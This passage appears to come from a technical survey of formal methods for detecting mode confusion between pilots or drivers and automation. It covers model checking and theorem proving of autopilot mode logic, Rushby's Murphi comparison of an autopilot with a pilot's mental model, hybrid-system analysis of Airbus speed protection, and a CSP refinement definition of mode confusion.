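By 2003 the University of Minnesota had joined the work, and the group had written a new specification in RSML-e, a close relative of Leveson's SpecTRM-RL with the same AND/OR tables. Miller, Tribble and colleagues explain in *Proving the Shalls* that the earlier studies had used one model for simulation and another, written by hand, for the proofs. This time, software translated the specification for PVS and for a model checker called NuSMV, so the tools analysed the same specification that people had reviewed.

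Joshi and colleagues used it to ask how the system can enter its "off-normal" modes. Sarter and Woods had found that most difficulties with modes arise in unusual situations where time is short, such as an aborted takeoff. A committee of engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists picked three modes to examine, including ROLL. ROLL is a surprising choice because it is the default lateral mode, but the pilot never selects it directly. It becomes active when another lateral mode ends and nothing takes its place, which many different events can cause.

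The group started with 19 ways of entering ROLL that they already knew, and first tried to prove that each one leads there. Often the proof failed. For example, they had written that the system enters ROLL if a pilot presses the button for flight level change, a vertical mode, while the mode annunciations are off. That proof failed because one of the pilots might press the heading button at the same moment, which selects heading mode instead. They corrected the condition to require that nobody requests another lateral mode at the same time. This step guards against the fault that Lüttgen and Carreno had found in the earlier list, because the proof now fails for any entry that is too broad.

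They then tried to prove that the list was complete:

If ROLL was not selected before, and none of the known ways occurs, then ROLL is not selected afterwards.

The unfinished cases led them to two more ways, which brought the list to 21, and the proof then succeeded. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, so the result is a modest discovery about this aircraft. But people who knew the specification well had been unable to write the full list without the tools.

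Joshi and colleagues ran the analysis in both NuSMV and PVS and found both useful. NuSMV took less effort, because the mode logic consists almost entirely of on/off values and short lists of options. But it gives only one counterexample at a time, and the engineer has to recognise when several in a row come from the same condition. PVS shows all the failing cases together, so a skilled user can often see what they have in common.

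### What one switch does

The group looked for unintended side effects by writing down what each operator input should do to each part of the system. They then tried to prove that the input had exactly those effects, adding exceptions until the proof succeeded. The resulting short rules together describe everything each input does.

Their main example is the switch that turns a pilot's flight director on and off. The captain and the copilot each have a flight director. The group expected the switch not to affect the autopilot, and PVS confirmed this within seconds. The group needed several attempts to correctly describe the switch's effect on the mode annunciations.

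| Before the pilot presses the switch | Annunciations afterwards |
|---|---|
| The annunciations are off | On |
| The annunciations are on, and at least one of these holds: the pilot's own flight director is off, the aircraft is too fast, the autopilot is on, or the other pilot's flight director is on | On |
| The annunciations are on, and none of those conditions holds | Off |

There are good reasons for some of this behaviour. Miller and Potts note that aviation rules require the modes to be displayed whenever the autopilot is on. Even so, the people who wrote the full specification found it hard to predict how each part of the system would respond to this one switch.

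The same table reveals a hidden mode, which Joshi and colleagues found by checking whether the pilot can see each condition in the rule. The pilot's display shows the annunciations, the pilot's own flight director and the autopilot, and an alarm sounds if the aircraft is too fast. The other pilot's flight director appears only on the other pilot's display. So when a captain presses the switch to clear the screen, the annunciations may disappear one time and stay another, and nothing on the captain's own instruments shows why.

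Joshi and colleagues thought this was probably not a significant source of mode confusion. They were more interested in a systematic way to find hidden modes in a large specification. Once each button has a short rule, a reviewer can check the rule's conditions one by one against a picture of the cockpit.

### Different modes, different displays

A pilot cannot tell two modes apart if they produce the same display. To look for such pairs, the group tried to prove this theorem, in which s and t are any two states of the system:

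For all s and t: modes(s) ≠ modes(t) → annunciations(s) ≠ annunciations(t)

The arrow means "implies". A flight guidance system has two identical halves, one for each side of the aircraft, and in most modes the inactive half copies the active one. The theorem assumes that the same half is active in both states.

The properties in the earlier examples all concern a state and the one that follows it. Model checkers such as NuSMV are made for such properties, and their specification languages describe what happens along a path from one state to the next. But s and t need not lie on the same path. One might be a moment in a climb and the other a moment in a descent on a different flight. NuSMV's language cannot express a comparison between two unrelated states. The theorem prover PVS can, so the group used it.

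They proved a smaller result for each mode and then combined the results. For ROLL, the display receives one signal for whether ROLL is active and another for whether the annunciations are on. The ROLL signal is off both when ROLL is inactive and when the annunciations are off, so the proof needs both signals to tell the two cases apart.

The theorem turned out to be true, even though the same specification contains a hidden mode, because the group's list of modes omits the other pilot's flight director. The list includes the pilot's own flight director, the autopilot and all the lateral and vertical modes. Two states that differ only in the other pilot's flight director therefore count as having the same modes, so the theorem does not require different displays. This is a limitation, because an analyst may also forget to list a mode that designers forgot to display.

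The theorem also requires only that the displays differ, even if a pilot would not notice the difference. In the 1999 model, the annunciations for an armed navigation mode and an armed approach mode differ only in the small lights beside their buttons. If the lights count as annunciations, that pair passes the test.

### Deciding which findings matter

Miller and Potts wrote that people would have to judge each candidate case by case, and the vertical speed wheel shows why. Turning the wheel in PITCH or vertical speed mode changes the target but not the mode, whereas turning it in altitude hold cancels that mode and selects PITCH. This fits Leveson's description of an input that the system interprets differently in different modes. But using one wheel for several purposes saves space on a crowded panel, and a pilot may expect to leave an altitude by turning it. The formulas don't include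 pilots' expectations, so the tools cannot determine whether this design would confuse a pilot.

Miller and Potts connected a working model of the automation to a mock-up of the control panel and flight display, so that designers, pilots and human-factors experts could press the buttons and watch the modes change on a diagram. They report that every demonstration started a lively debate. The diagram also revealed an inconsistency that several inspections of the written specification had missed. Arming the lateral approach mode immediately takes control from the other lateral modes, but arming the vertical approach mode leaves the current vertical mode in control. Such reviews fall far short of a trial, and neither Miller and Potts nor Joshi and colleagues measured how many of the flagged features actually confuse pilots.

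Better evidence that the tools can handle a real product comes from Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, which describes their use on the FCS 5000, a family of flight control systems that Rockwell Collins makes for business and regional jets. Its mode logic had 36 modes, 172 events and 488 transitions. Analysis of an early version found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker. The product's engineers thought testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17, and would probably have missed one more. These were errors in the mode logic, though, and fixing them does not necessarily make a system less confusing.

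### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed or, behind slower traffic, at a set distance from the car in front. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton searched ISO 15622:2018, the international standard for these systems, for features that could confuse a driver. They used the standard's English text to build a state machine with seven modes, including Standby, Speed Control, Following, and Hold, which applies when the car has stopped behind another.

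They kept four of Leveson's six categories. They dropped unintended side effects, which they took to concern parts of the system other than its modes, and lack of feedback, which depends on a display that nobody has designed at this stage. Three of the four are inconsistent behaviour, operator authority limits and indirect mode changes. They recast the fourth, the ambiguous interface, as nondeterminism, meaning that the specification allows more than one next mode in exactly the same circumstances. For each category they wrote a property that holds only if the flaw is absent.

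| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Determinism | The current mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and all of the system's variables together fix the next mode |
| Consistent behaviour | The same, but counting only the variables the driver can see (in this model, the car's speed) |
| Operator authority | When the driver does something, that input and the current mode alone fix the next mode |
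| Direct mode changes only | If the driver does nothing, the mode stays the same |

The first three properties, like the theorem about annunciations, compare two states. Byrnes and Sturton checked them without a theorem prover by putting two copies of the car into one model. For determinism, both copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, and the tool searches for a case where they end up in different modes. A small program repeats the search, adding each violation as an exception, until no more are found. Joshi and colleagues described the same exploration, but their method needed an expert to guide a proof.

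Byrnes and Sturton's 2019 conference poster, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, gives an early count. It lists 23 transitions that broke determinism, which they traced to three major ambiguities in the standard, and 52 that broke at least one of the interface properties. Their full paper gives higher figures, with 116 violations in all: 46 of determinism, 38 of consistent behaviour, 8 of operator authority and 24 of direct mode changes. They do not explain the difference. Since 46 is twice 23, the later search may have counted each disagreement between the two copies in both orders, but that is a guess.

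The two kinds of violation affect drivers differently. Suppose the driver presses the cancel button just as the car in front slows down. The standard does not specify whether the system should go to Standby, because of the button, or to Following, because of the traffic. A manufacturer has to choose one, so an owner could learn what that car does and still be surprised by a rental car built to the same standard. The interface violations can occur within a single car. The system leaves Hold for Standby when an internal timer runs out, and a driver who cannot see the timer may think the car is still in Hold.

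Byrnes and Sturton also tried to work out which violations could cause a crash. They simulated the driver's car between two others in eight traffic situations, such as changing lanes while the car in front brakes. In the simulation, a confused driver does what would be right if the car were in the mode they think it is in, then corrects the mistake 1.5 seconds later. A violation counted as dangerous if this led to a collision from a starting position that would have been safe for a driver who was not confused. By this test, 62 of the 116 violations were dangerous, including all eight that concerned operator authority.

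This gives an engineer some basis for deciding what to fix first, which Leveson's list does not. The number depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The cars start only 4.5 metres apart, a distance that a car at the model's top speed of 40 metres a second covers in about a tenth of a second, and every driver is assumed to notice the mistake after the same delay. No real drivers took part in the study. Removing every ambiguity that the search finds would not necessarily help, because, as Byrnes and Sturton note on the poster, a car that reported everything would give its driver too much information.

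## Rushby's method: running the system and the mental model side by side

The searches described so far cover only the automation, so people must judge for themselves what a pilot would expect. Rushby included the pilot's expectations in the search. He wrote the automation as one state machine and a plausible mental model of it as another, then had a program feed both the same events in every possible order and look for a sequence after which the two no longer match. Such a sequence is a potential automation surprise. The program prints it step by step, so a designer can change the automation, the display or the training and search again. Rushby presented the method in 1999 and published it in a journal in 2002, using kill-the-capture as his example.

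### Choosing a mental model

In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) recommend comparing a design with a generic mental model rather than an individual pilot's. Psychologists can work out an individual's model through observation and questionnaires, but comparing a design with it would mostly reveal something about that pilot. An analyst can take the generic model from the training manual, which is partly meant to give pilots a workable model, or write down a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle".

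In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) gives a further reason why a generic model is enough. He argues that most surprises in the literature come from "appallingly bad designs" rather than one operator's peculiar misunderstanding. No simple mental model could accurately predict how these designs behave, so even a crude model will expose them.

In the mental model for kill-the-capture, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. Once the pilot arms a capture, it stays in force until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot switches it off. The model leaves out ALT CAP, which is not necessarily a fault, because a useful mental model omits whatever the operator does not need to know. A pilot may know about ALT CAP and think of it as just the way the autopilot carries out the capture. The search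 has to show whether the pilot needs to know about ALT CAP.

Rushby and colleagues first compared the two with diagrams. The mental model has three states: holding altitude, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot has four, because capture is active both when ALT is armed during the climb and when the autopilot is in ALT CAP near the top. Merging those two states into one should make the diagrams match.

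The mental model and the merged diagram of the autopilot differ in one place. In the mental model, selecting VERT SPD or IAS during an active capture leaves the capture active. In the merged diagram, the same selection may leave the capture active or end it, depending on which of the two merged states the autopilot was in. A pilot who does not distinguish those states cannot predict the result.

### The autopilot in six rules

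Diagrams are enough for four states, but larger designs need a program. Rushby used Murphi (usually written Murφ), which David Dill's group at Stanford University developed. The user lists the system's variables and the rules for changing them. Murphi then applies the rules in every possible order and checks the invariant in each state it reaches.

The model has three variables. "Pitch mode" can be VERT SPD, IAS, ALT CAP or ALT HLD. "Capture armed" records whether the autopilot has ALT armed. "Ideal capture" records whether a capture is in force according to the mental model. Four of the six rules represent pilot actions, and the other two, "near" and "arrived", represent events in the flight.

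| Rule | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| VSPD: the pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes VERT SPD | None |
| IAS: the pilot selects air speed | Pitch mode becomes IAS | None |
| HLD: the pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes ALT HLD | None |
| ALT: the pilot presses the capture button | Capture armed switches from off to on, or from on to off | Ideal capture switches in the same way |
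| near: the aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and capture is no longer armed | None |
| arrived: the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If pitch mode is ALT CAP or capture is armed, pitch mode becomes ALT HLD and capture is no longer armed | Ideal capture goes off |

The rules allow the aircraft to arrive at an altitude before it comes near that altitude. Rushby left such impossible sequences in because they do no harm unless they cause a false alarm. He also wrote that he had no idea whether the rules match the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since he meant them only to explain the method.

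The invariant states when the two machines agree:

ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is ALT CAP)

The right-hand side is true in both states that the diagrams merged, so the invariant requires the mental model to have a capture in force exactly when the autopilot is going to level the aircraft off.

### Three error traces

When an invariant is broken, Murphi prints an error trace, which lists the events that led to the violation and the values of the variables after each event. Rushby obtained three traces, changing the design after each. All three start in VERT SPD with no capture armed.

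| Design | Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ALT | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| | near | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Holds |
| | VSPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes | Broken |
| With the 1997 repair | ALT | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| | HLD | ALT HLD | No | Yes | Broken |
| With altitude hold restored | ALT | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Holds |
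| | near | ALT CAP | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| | ALT | ALT CAP | No | No | Broken |

Murphi found the first trace, kill-the-capture, in 0.24 seconds. The two machines still match after "near" and differ only when the pilot selects VERT SPD.

Rushby then made the two changes that Leveson and Palmer had proposed, so that arrival leads to altitude hold only if capture is armed, and ALT HLD rather than ALT CAP disarms the capture. In Rushby's model, the second change means that "near" no longer disarms the capture, which fixes the original problem. The HLD rule now has to disarm the capture too, because the pitch mode also becomes ALT HLD when the pilot selects that mode.

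The second trace shows the result. Suppose a crew has armed the autopilot to capture 5,000 feet and is passing 3,000 when the controller asks them to level off there for a minute. The pilot selects altitude hold, which silently disarms the capture. When the pilot later selects VERT SPD to resume the climb, the aircraft will climb through 5,000 feet, as it did in the simulator. The original design did not have this flaw, because selecting altitude hold left the capture armed.

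Leveson and Palmer had not reported this behaviour in their manual analysis. Rushby found the same behaviour in their specification, so his translation had not introduced it. He acknowledged their warning that the repair might cause trouble elsewhere, but Murphi produced a specific sequence of two button presses that causes the problem.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on what pilots expect the hold button to do. A pilot who thinks selecting altitude hold cancels the earlier instruction would not be surprised. Rushby considered several interpretations reasonable and did not know what the real aircraft does. He decided that altitude hold should only suspend the capture until the pilot resumed the climb. He therefore changed the HLD rule so that it no longer disarmed the capture, and kept the rest of the repair.

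The third trace concerns a second press of the capture button. If the pilot presses it again before the aircraft is near the altitude, capture is off in both machines. If the second press comes after the switch to ALT CAP, capture is off in the mental model, but the autopilot is still levelling off. In the model, the autopilot would also not go to altitude hold on arrival, because the repaired rule requires capture to be armed.

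This problem comes partly from Rushby's decision to model the button as a toggle. Leveson and Palmer had specified a button that the pilot pushes in or pulls out, so the same sequence cannot occur in their version. Rushby suspected that their version has a similar problem, since the button's position can stop matching the autopilot's state. He saw no obvious best solution and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP.

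### The seven states of the final design

With that change, Murphi reported no errors after finding 7 reachable states and applying rules 41 times. The three variables have 16 possible combinations of values, so the other 9 cannot occur.

The search is small enough to repeat by hand. The table below lists the seven states, and the last six columns give the number of the state that follows each event.

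| State | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | VSPD | IAS | HLD | ALT | near | arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VERT SPD | No | No | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | IAS | No | No | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | ALT HLD | No | No | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | IAS | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | ALT HLD | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
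| 7 | ALT CAP | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 | 6 | ignored | 7 | 3 |

Every event leads to a state already in the table, so the table contains every reachable state. Excluding the ignored button, the last six columns have 41 entries, which matches Murphi's count. Both sides of the invariant are false in states 1 to 3 and true in states 4 to 7. Kill-the-capture now goes from state 1 to 4 to 7 and back to 4, where the climb still has its limit.

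The table also contains behaviour that the search did not flag. From state 7, selecting VERT SPD leads to state 4, and another "near" event leads back to 7. This is the "ping-ponging" that Leveson and Palmer had warned about. Similarly, selecting altitude hold in state 7 leads to state 6, and "near" leads back to 7. A pilot who pressed ALT HLD at 4,800 feet to stay there could see the autopilot resume the climb to 5,000. Rushby wanted altitude hold to suspend the capture, but his "near" rule does not check whether the aircraft is in altitude hold.

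This may be a false alarm, since an aircraft holding its altitude gets no nearer to its target. The problem would be real if the autopilot kept testing whether the target was within range. Murphi could not have flagged it in either case, because the mental model records only whether a capture is in force, and one is in force in all of these states. The search can detect violations only of expectations that the analyst has included in the mental model.

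### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far the model has assumed that the pilot's memory is perfect. At Dill's suggestion, Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can apply at any time and reverses ideal capture. It represents a pilot who remembers the opposite of the truth. Murphi reported numerous errors, because reversing ideal capture in any of the seven states breaks the invariant.

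Rushby then supposed that the cockpit had a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and that the pilot looked at it before every action. In the model, each of the four pilot rules now begins by copying the value of capture armed into ideal capture. The invariant still fails, because Murphi checks it in every state, including those between a lapse of memory and the pilot's next look at the light.

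Rushby argued that the two machines need to agree only after the pilot acts, so that pilots can predict the consequences of their own actions. He removed the invariant and placed the same equation at the end of each pilot rule, where Murphi checks it only when that rule is applied. The search then found no errors. Rushby concluded that the design would not surprise either a forgetful pilot who follows the light or a pilot with a good memory who ignores it.

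The result for the forgetful pilot is weaker than it sounds. After the pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, the pitch mode cannot be ALT CAP, so the equation only requires ideal capture to equal capture armed, and the rule has just made them equal. The check would therefore succeed whatever the autopilot does when it nears the altitude, and would even pass the original design if that design also ignored the capture button during ALT CAP. Rushby remarked that the result is easy to see by inspection.

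The original autopilot already had such an indicator, the window that showed ALT, but it apparently went blank between the captain looking at the display and turning the wheel. Rushby's rules cannot represent that delay, because in them the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step. An analyst could split each action into two rules, one for looking and one for acting, so that "near" could happen between them. Kill-the-capture would then reappear in the original design but not in the repaired one, provided the pilot's memory did not also fail between looking and acting.

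### Why Rushby wrote expectations as a machine

Model checkers usually test properties written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always or eventually happens. In Leveson and Palmer's description, the pilot expects that arming an altitude will eventually lead to acquiring and holding it. Rushby gives two reasons for not writing this expectation in temporal logic, though the notation seems well suited to it. First, the statement needs an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture, which Rushby found awkward to express. Second, it connects a setting in the autopilot with a height in the outside world, so the model would have to include how an aircraft climbs.

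Writing the expectation as a second machine avoids both problems. The ALT rule handles the exception by switching ideal capture off again, and reaching the altitude is an event that needs no number. The property to check is then the single equation relating the two machines. The second machine also helps with the capture button, which is a toggle. Whether a toggle is on depends on whether it has been pressed an odd or even number of times. Standard linear temporal logic cannot express that in terms of the presses alone, but one on/off variable can track it.

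Rushby also thought a state machine represented the operator better than logical formulas did. Butler and colleagues had expressed users' expectations as formulas, which Rushby said allowed only a simple model of the user. He pointed out that psychologists had introduced mental models because deductive rules had not described human thought adequately.

The method is also meant to find faults, not to prove that there are none, so Rushby could accept a rough description of the autopilot and an invented pilot. Someone can check whether any problem the search reports is real. A search that finds no problem rules out the stated disagreement in the real system, provided the rules describe the autopilot correctly, because the model allows everything the real autopilot can do and more. But pilots with other expectations could still be surprised.

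A small model also makes it quick to try out designs. None of Rushby's searches took more than a quarter of a second on a 400 MHz computer, and he estimated that changing a rule and examining the result took a few minutes. In that time he tested a published repair, found a flaw in it and tried two further changes. Simulator trials with pilots would have taken far longer and covered only some of the possible sequences, though a test pilot's expectations are a better guide to an airline pilot's than an invented mental model is.

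He suggested that an analyst could also turn an instruction manual into a state machine and check it against the system it describes, or check a mental model of the A320 against the A340 to find out what pilots changing aircraft need to learn. If even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby proposes a design procedure based on the same search. The designers first check a detailed mental model, such as one from the draft manual, against the automation. They then simplify the model in the ways that experience simplifies pilots' models, according to Denis Javaux's account, and check it again. If either check fails, they revise the design. The procedure is meant to force the design into a form that a simple model can predict. Rushby does not claim that the resulting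 model would match any real pilot's.

Rushby concedes that his method covers only a small part of what goes on in an operator's mind. It does not deal with pilots who know the right model but fail to recall it, or who have too much to attend to. He also wanted to try the method on a more realistic example.

### When no mental model can be right

In *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, Rushby (2001) applied the method to the Boeing 737 autopilot, using descriptions by Asaf Degani and colleagues. The autopilot's behaviour depends on how several altitudes compare, so this model had to represent altitude as well as the order of events. Rushby gave the aircraft eleven possible altitudes and let it move up or down one level at a time.

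Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet in vertical speed mode and the autopilot begins its capture at 25,000. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a new altitude. If the new altitude is 26,500, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off. If it is 25,500, the aircraft descends to it and levels off. But if it is 24,500, the aircraft keeps climbing without limit, because the autopilot has stored the altitude at which the capture began and, during a climb, will go only to a new altitude above that one.

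Rushby tried two mental models. In the first, which a pilot might form from common cases, the autopilot always goes to the dialled altitude once a capture has begun. Rushby's check with Murphi showed that this model fails in cases like dialling 24,500. In the second, taken from the training manual, turning the dial during a capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. In that mode, dialling an altitude the aircraft has already passed removes the limit, so a pilot would expect an endless climb after dialling 25,500, but the aircraft descends.

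No compromise between the two models can work, because the display does not show the altitude at which the capture began, so two situations can look identical to the pilot and have different outcomes. Rushby considered the design flawed. Better training on the existing display could not have removed the problem, which supports his case for generic mental models.

### Speed protection on Airbus aircraft

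His third example was an automatic safeguard on the Airbus A320. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, explain how the safeguard could make an aircraft climb during its landing approach. A pilot can tell the autopilot to descend at a chosen vertical speed or flight path angle. If the descent is steep, the aircraft may gain too much speed even with the engines at idle. At the maximum permitted speed, the autopilot automatically switches to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed. It selects open descent if the altitude the crew dialled in is below the aircraft, and open climb if it is above.

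On an approach, crews set that altitude to the height they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. Late in the descent, the aircraft is below this altitude. Extending the flaps lowers the maximum permitted speed, so if the pilots extend them too early, the aircraft is suddenly too fast. The autopilot then selects open climb, and the aircraft climbs while the pilots are trying to land.

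The first model of this system had six variables and about ten rules. It recorded whether the aircraft was above or below each limit but not its actual speed or height. Crow and colleagues required that a descending aircraft never enter open climb, and Murphi found the sequence that violates this requirement. Murphi found no violation when they modelled Airbus's later solution, in which the autopilot stays in its descent mode and descends less steeply to keep the speed down.

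They also compared the original design with a mental model that left out the rare switch to open climb. Murphi "predictably" reported the mismatch. This result was almost certain, because the omitted transition is the one that causes the surprise. The comparison illustrates what happens when a pilot forgets that transition, but it gives no evidence that pilots do forget it.

### Adding the motion of the aircraft

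The A320 model did not include the aircraft's motion. In *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) considered this a valid objection to the earlier work, including Rushby's own. Pilots often cannot see the state of the automation, but they can see and feel what the aircraft does. A true surprise should therefore be a difference between how they expect the aircraft to move and how it actually moves.

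Including that motion makes the search much harder. An accurate model uses a different set of differential equations for each configuration of the aircraft, such as flaps in or out. A system that combines continuous motion with distinct modes is called a hybrid system. Accurate simulation can follow only one flight at a time, and the methods that cover all possible flights can seldom handle more than five continuous variables.

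Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with simple relations between the present and the future. For example, if the aircraft is pitched up, its altitude will be greater later, but the relation does not give the rate of climb. They argued that this is enough for studying human-automation interaction, because pilots too can imagine the motion only roughly. It would not be enough for designing the autopilot's control laws, which engineers tune closely to the aircraft.

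Their model has separate parts for the pilots, the automation and the aircraft. The pilots have a "mental mode" of climbing, descending or level flight, and they can turn dials and move the flaps in ways that fit that mode. A fourth part monitors the other three and marks any sequence that breaks one of the relations, so the search can ignore it. A fifth part raises an alarm if the aircraft climbs strongly while the pilots' mental mode is descending.

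Altitude and speed can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many states and Murphi cannot visit them all. The group instead used infinite bounded model checking, which looks for a sequence of steps, up to a set length, that raises the alarm. The tool translates this search into logical and arithmetic conditions, and a program called an SMT solver looks for values that satisfy them. The group set the limit at 20 steps, so the search can miss a surprise that takes longer to develop, unless the analyst adds a further proof.

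The tool reported a problem in a fraction of a second, but its first example was implausible. The air speed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, just over the limit of 400, and later fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. None of the relations restricted the speed, so the solver could assign any values. The group then limited changes in speed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch. In the next example, which was much more plausible, the crew has dialled in an altitude of 3,291.

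| Step | Autopilot mode | Air speed | Altitude | Maximum speed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other | 200 | 3,000 | 400 | The pilots choose a gentle descent |
| 2 | Flight path angle | 201 | 2,989 | 400 | The pilots extend the flaps |
| 3 | Flight path angle | 200 | 2,988 | 180 | Speed protection changes the mode |
| 4 | Open climb | 201 | 2,989 | 180 | The aircraft begins to climb |
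| 5 | Open climb | 200 | 2,990 | 180 | The aircraft climbs strongly |
| 6 | Open climb | 190 | 3,291 | 180 | The alarm is raised |

The flaps cause the surprise, as they should, but the details are still crude. Bass and colleagues chose the speed limits somewhat arbitrarily because they did not know the true ones, and they point out that the descent angle and pitch are implausible. The aircraft also gains 301 feet in the last step while pitched up by only a few hundredths of a degree.

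The group could have added more relations to make the example more realistic. Some relations describe the aircraft more accurately, but others only push the solver towards a more believable example and may exclude things that a real aircraft can do. Relations of the second kind are useful for illustrating a surprise that the search has already found, but if an analyst keeps them in the model, a search that finds no surprises is no longer evidence that the design is safe.

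### Confirming the surprise in a simulator

A plausible example from a crude model still needs checking against a more detailed one. *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (Rushby, 2016) describes how Rushby worked with Gabriel Gelman and Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech to reproduce the speed-protection scenario in a simulator called Work Models that Compute. The model checker searches a very large number of sequences in little detail, and the simulator then runs a promising one in full detail.

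The scenario had already happened in service on 24 September 1994, when an Airbus A310 flying from Bucharest to Paris as Tarom flight 381 began to climb during its approach to Orly airport. According to Bass and colleagues, the pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle on, which kept commanding high thrust. They also set the trim fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down against it. When they eased the pressure, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled. The models explain the unexpected climb at the start of this sequence but not the pilots' response to it.

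*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) applies both methods to the Tarom incident. The simulation represents the pilots and the automation as separate agents and includes continuous motion, which is difficult to handle with model checking alone. A longer study, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), reports that both methods found the Tarom surprise and that the simulation found others in the same speed-protection logic.

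This qualifies Rushby's expectation that an exhaustive search of a simple model will find more than a partial search of a detailed one. The model checker reports only the condition that sets off its alarm, which in the 2011 model was a strong climb when the pilots expected to descend. Analysts can notice other things in a more detailed simulation of the flight. Both methods also started from an incident that investigators had already explained, so the study does not show how often either would find a surprise that nobody knew to look for.

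## Bredereke and Lankenau's method: mode confusion as a failed refinement

For each of his examples, Rushby decided what counted as a match between the automation and the mental model, and wrote it into his model as an equation. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), Bredereke and Lankenau wanted one definition of a match that would hold for any machine and any user. They complained that researchers used the term "mode confusion" intuitively and "with surprisingly different meanings". Some of the publications they surveyed gave no definition, some only implied one, and the explicit definitions were informal. In 1990, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby had defined a mode mathematically, as a function that gives each command its meaning, but he had not extended this to mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau published a fuller version of their definition in a journal in June 2005.

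An exact definition of mode confusion must allow for the delay between a confusion and its discovery. In Bredereke and Lankenau's small example, the machine has one more mode than the user's model, and the input b leads into that extra mode.

| Input | a | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's output | x | y | z | z |
| The output the user expects | x | y | z | x |

Bredereke and Lankenau compared what the machine may do next with what the user thinks it may do next. If they had compared only past outputs, the confusion would count as starting at the last input, when the user notices it.

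### What a telephone may refuse to do

They start from the rule that the user must not be surprised. This means that the machine must do nothing that the mental model rules out, and must not refuse to do anything that the mental model treats as certain. In their illustration, a phone must give either an alert tone or a busy tone after the user dials a number, and it must never ring itself. (The alert tone is the one a caller hears while the other phone is ringing.)

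To make the rule exact, Bredereke and Lankenau describe both the machine and the mental model in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. In CSP, a system is a process that takes part in events. A trace is a sequence of events that the process can perform, such as "dial, busy". A refusal set is a set of events that the process may block after a given trace. A trace together with a refusal set is called a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a phone that works correctly does not itself ring just after the user has dialled.

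Process P is a failures refinement of process S if P has no trace and no failure that S lacks:

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

Here the mental model is the specification S, and the machine P has to implement it.

The telephone example can be worked through by hand with the events "dial", "alert", "busy" and "ring", assuming that nothing happens after the first sound. An uncertain user expects an alert tone or a busy tone but cannot tell which. A demanding user expects both to be available, so that the phone will give whichever tone matches the state of the line at the other end.

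The two mental models have the same traces: the empty one, "dial", "dial, alert" and "dial, busy". They differ in what the phone may refuse after "dial". The uncertain user allows it to refuse either tone, because it may already be committed to the other, but not both. The demanding user allows it to refuse neither. Both users allow it to refuse to ring or to accept another number.

| What the phone does after dialling | What it refuses | Do its traces fit? | Does it surprise the uncertain user? | Does it surprise the demanding user? |
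|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right tone for the line | dial, ring | Yes | No | No |
| Always gives the alert tone | dial, ring, busy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stays silent | everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rings itself | dial, alert, busy | No | Yes | Yes |

A dead phone would pass a comparison of traces alone, because a silent phone never does anything the user has ruled out. Such a comparison also cannot distinguish the two users, whose traces are identical. Comparing refusals as well shows that the phone that always gives the alert tone suits the uncertain user but will surprise the demanding one, for example on a call to an engaged number.

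### Requirements, senses and safety

So far the user hears every tone, and every tone matters. The full definition has further parts for cases where this is not so.

REQ stands for the system's requirements, written as a black-box specification using only events observable from outside the machine. For example, a motorised wheelchair that has approached a wall and has not moved back since must not move further forward. This rule refers only to past events and needs no internal "blocked" setting. In the 2002 paper, REQ also includes facts about the surroundings, such as that a chair cannot hit a wall without first coming close to it. These facts exclude physically impossible sequences of events, which Rushby's rules had allowed.

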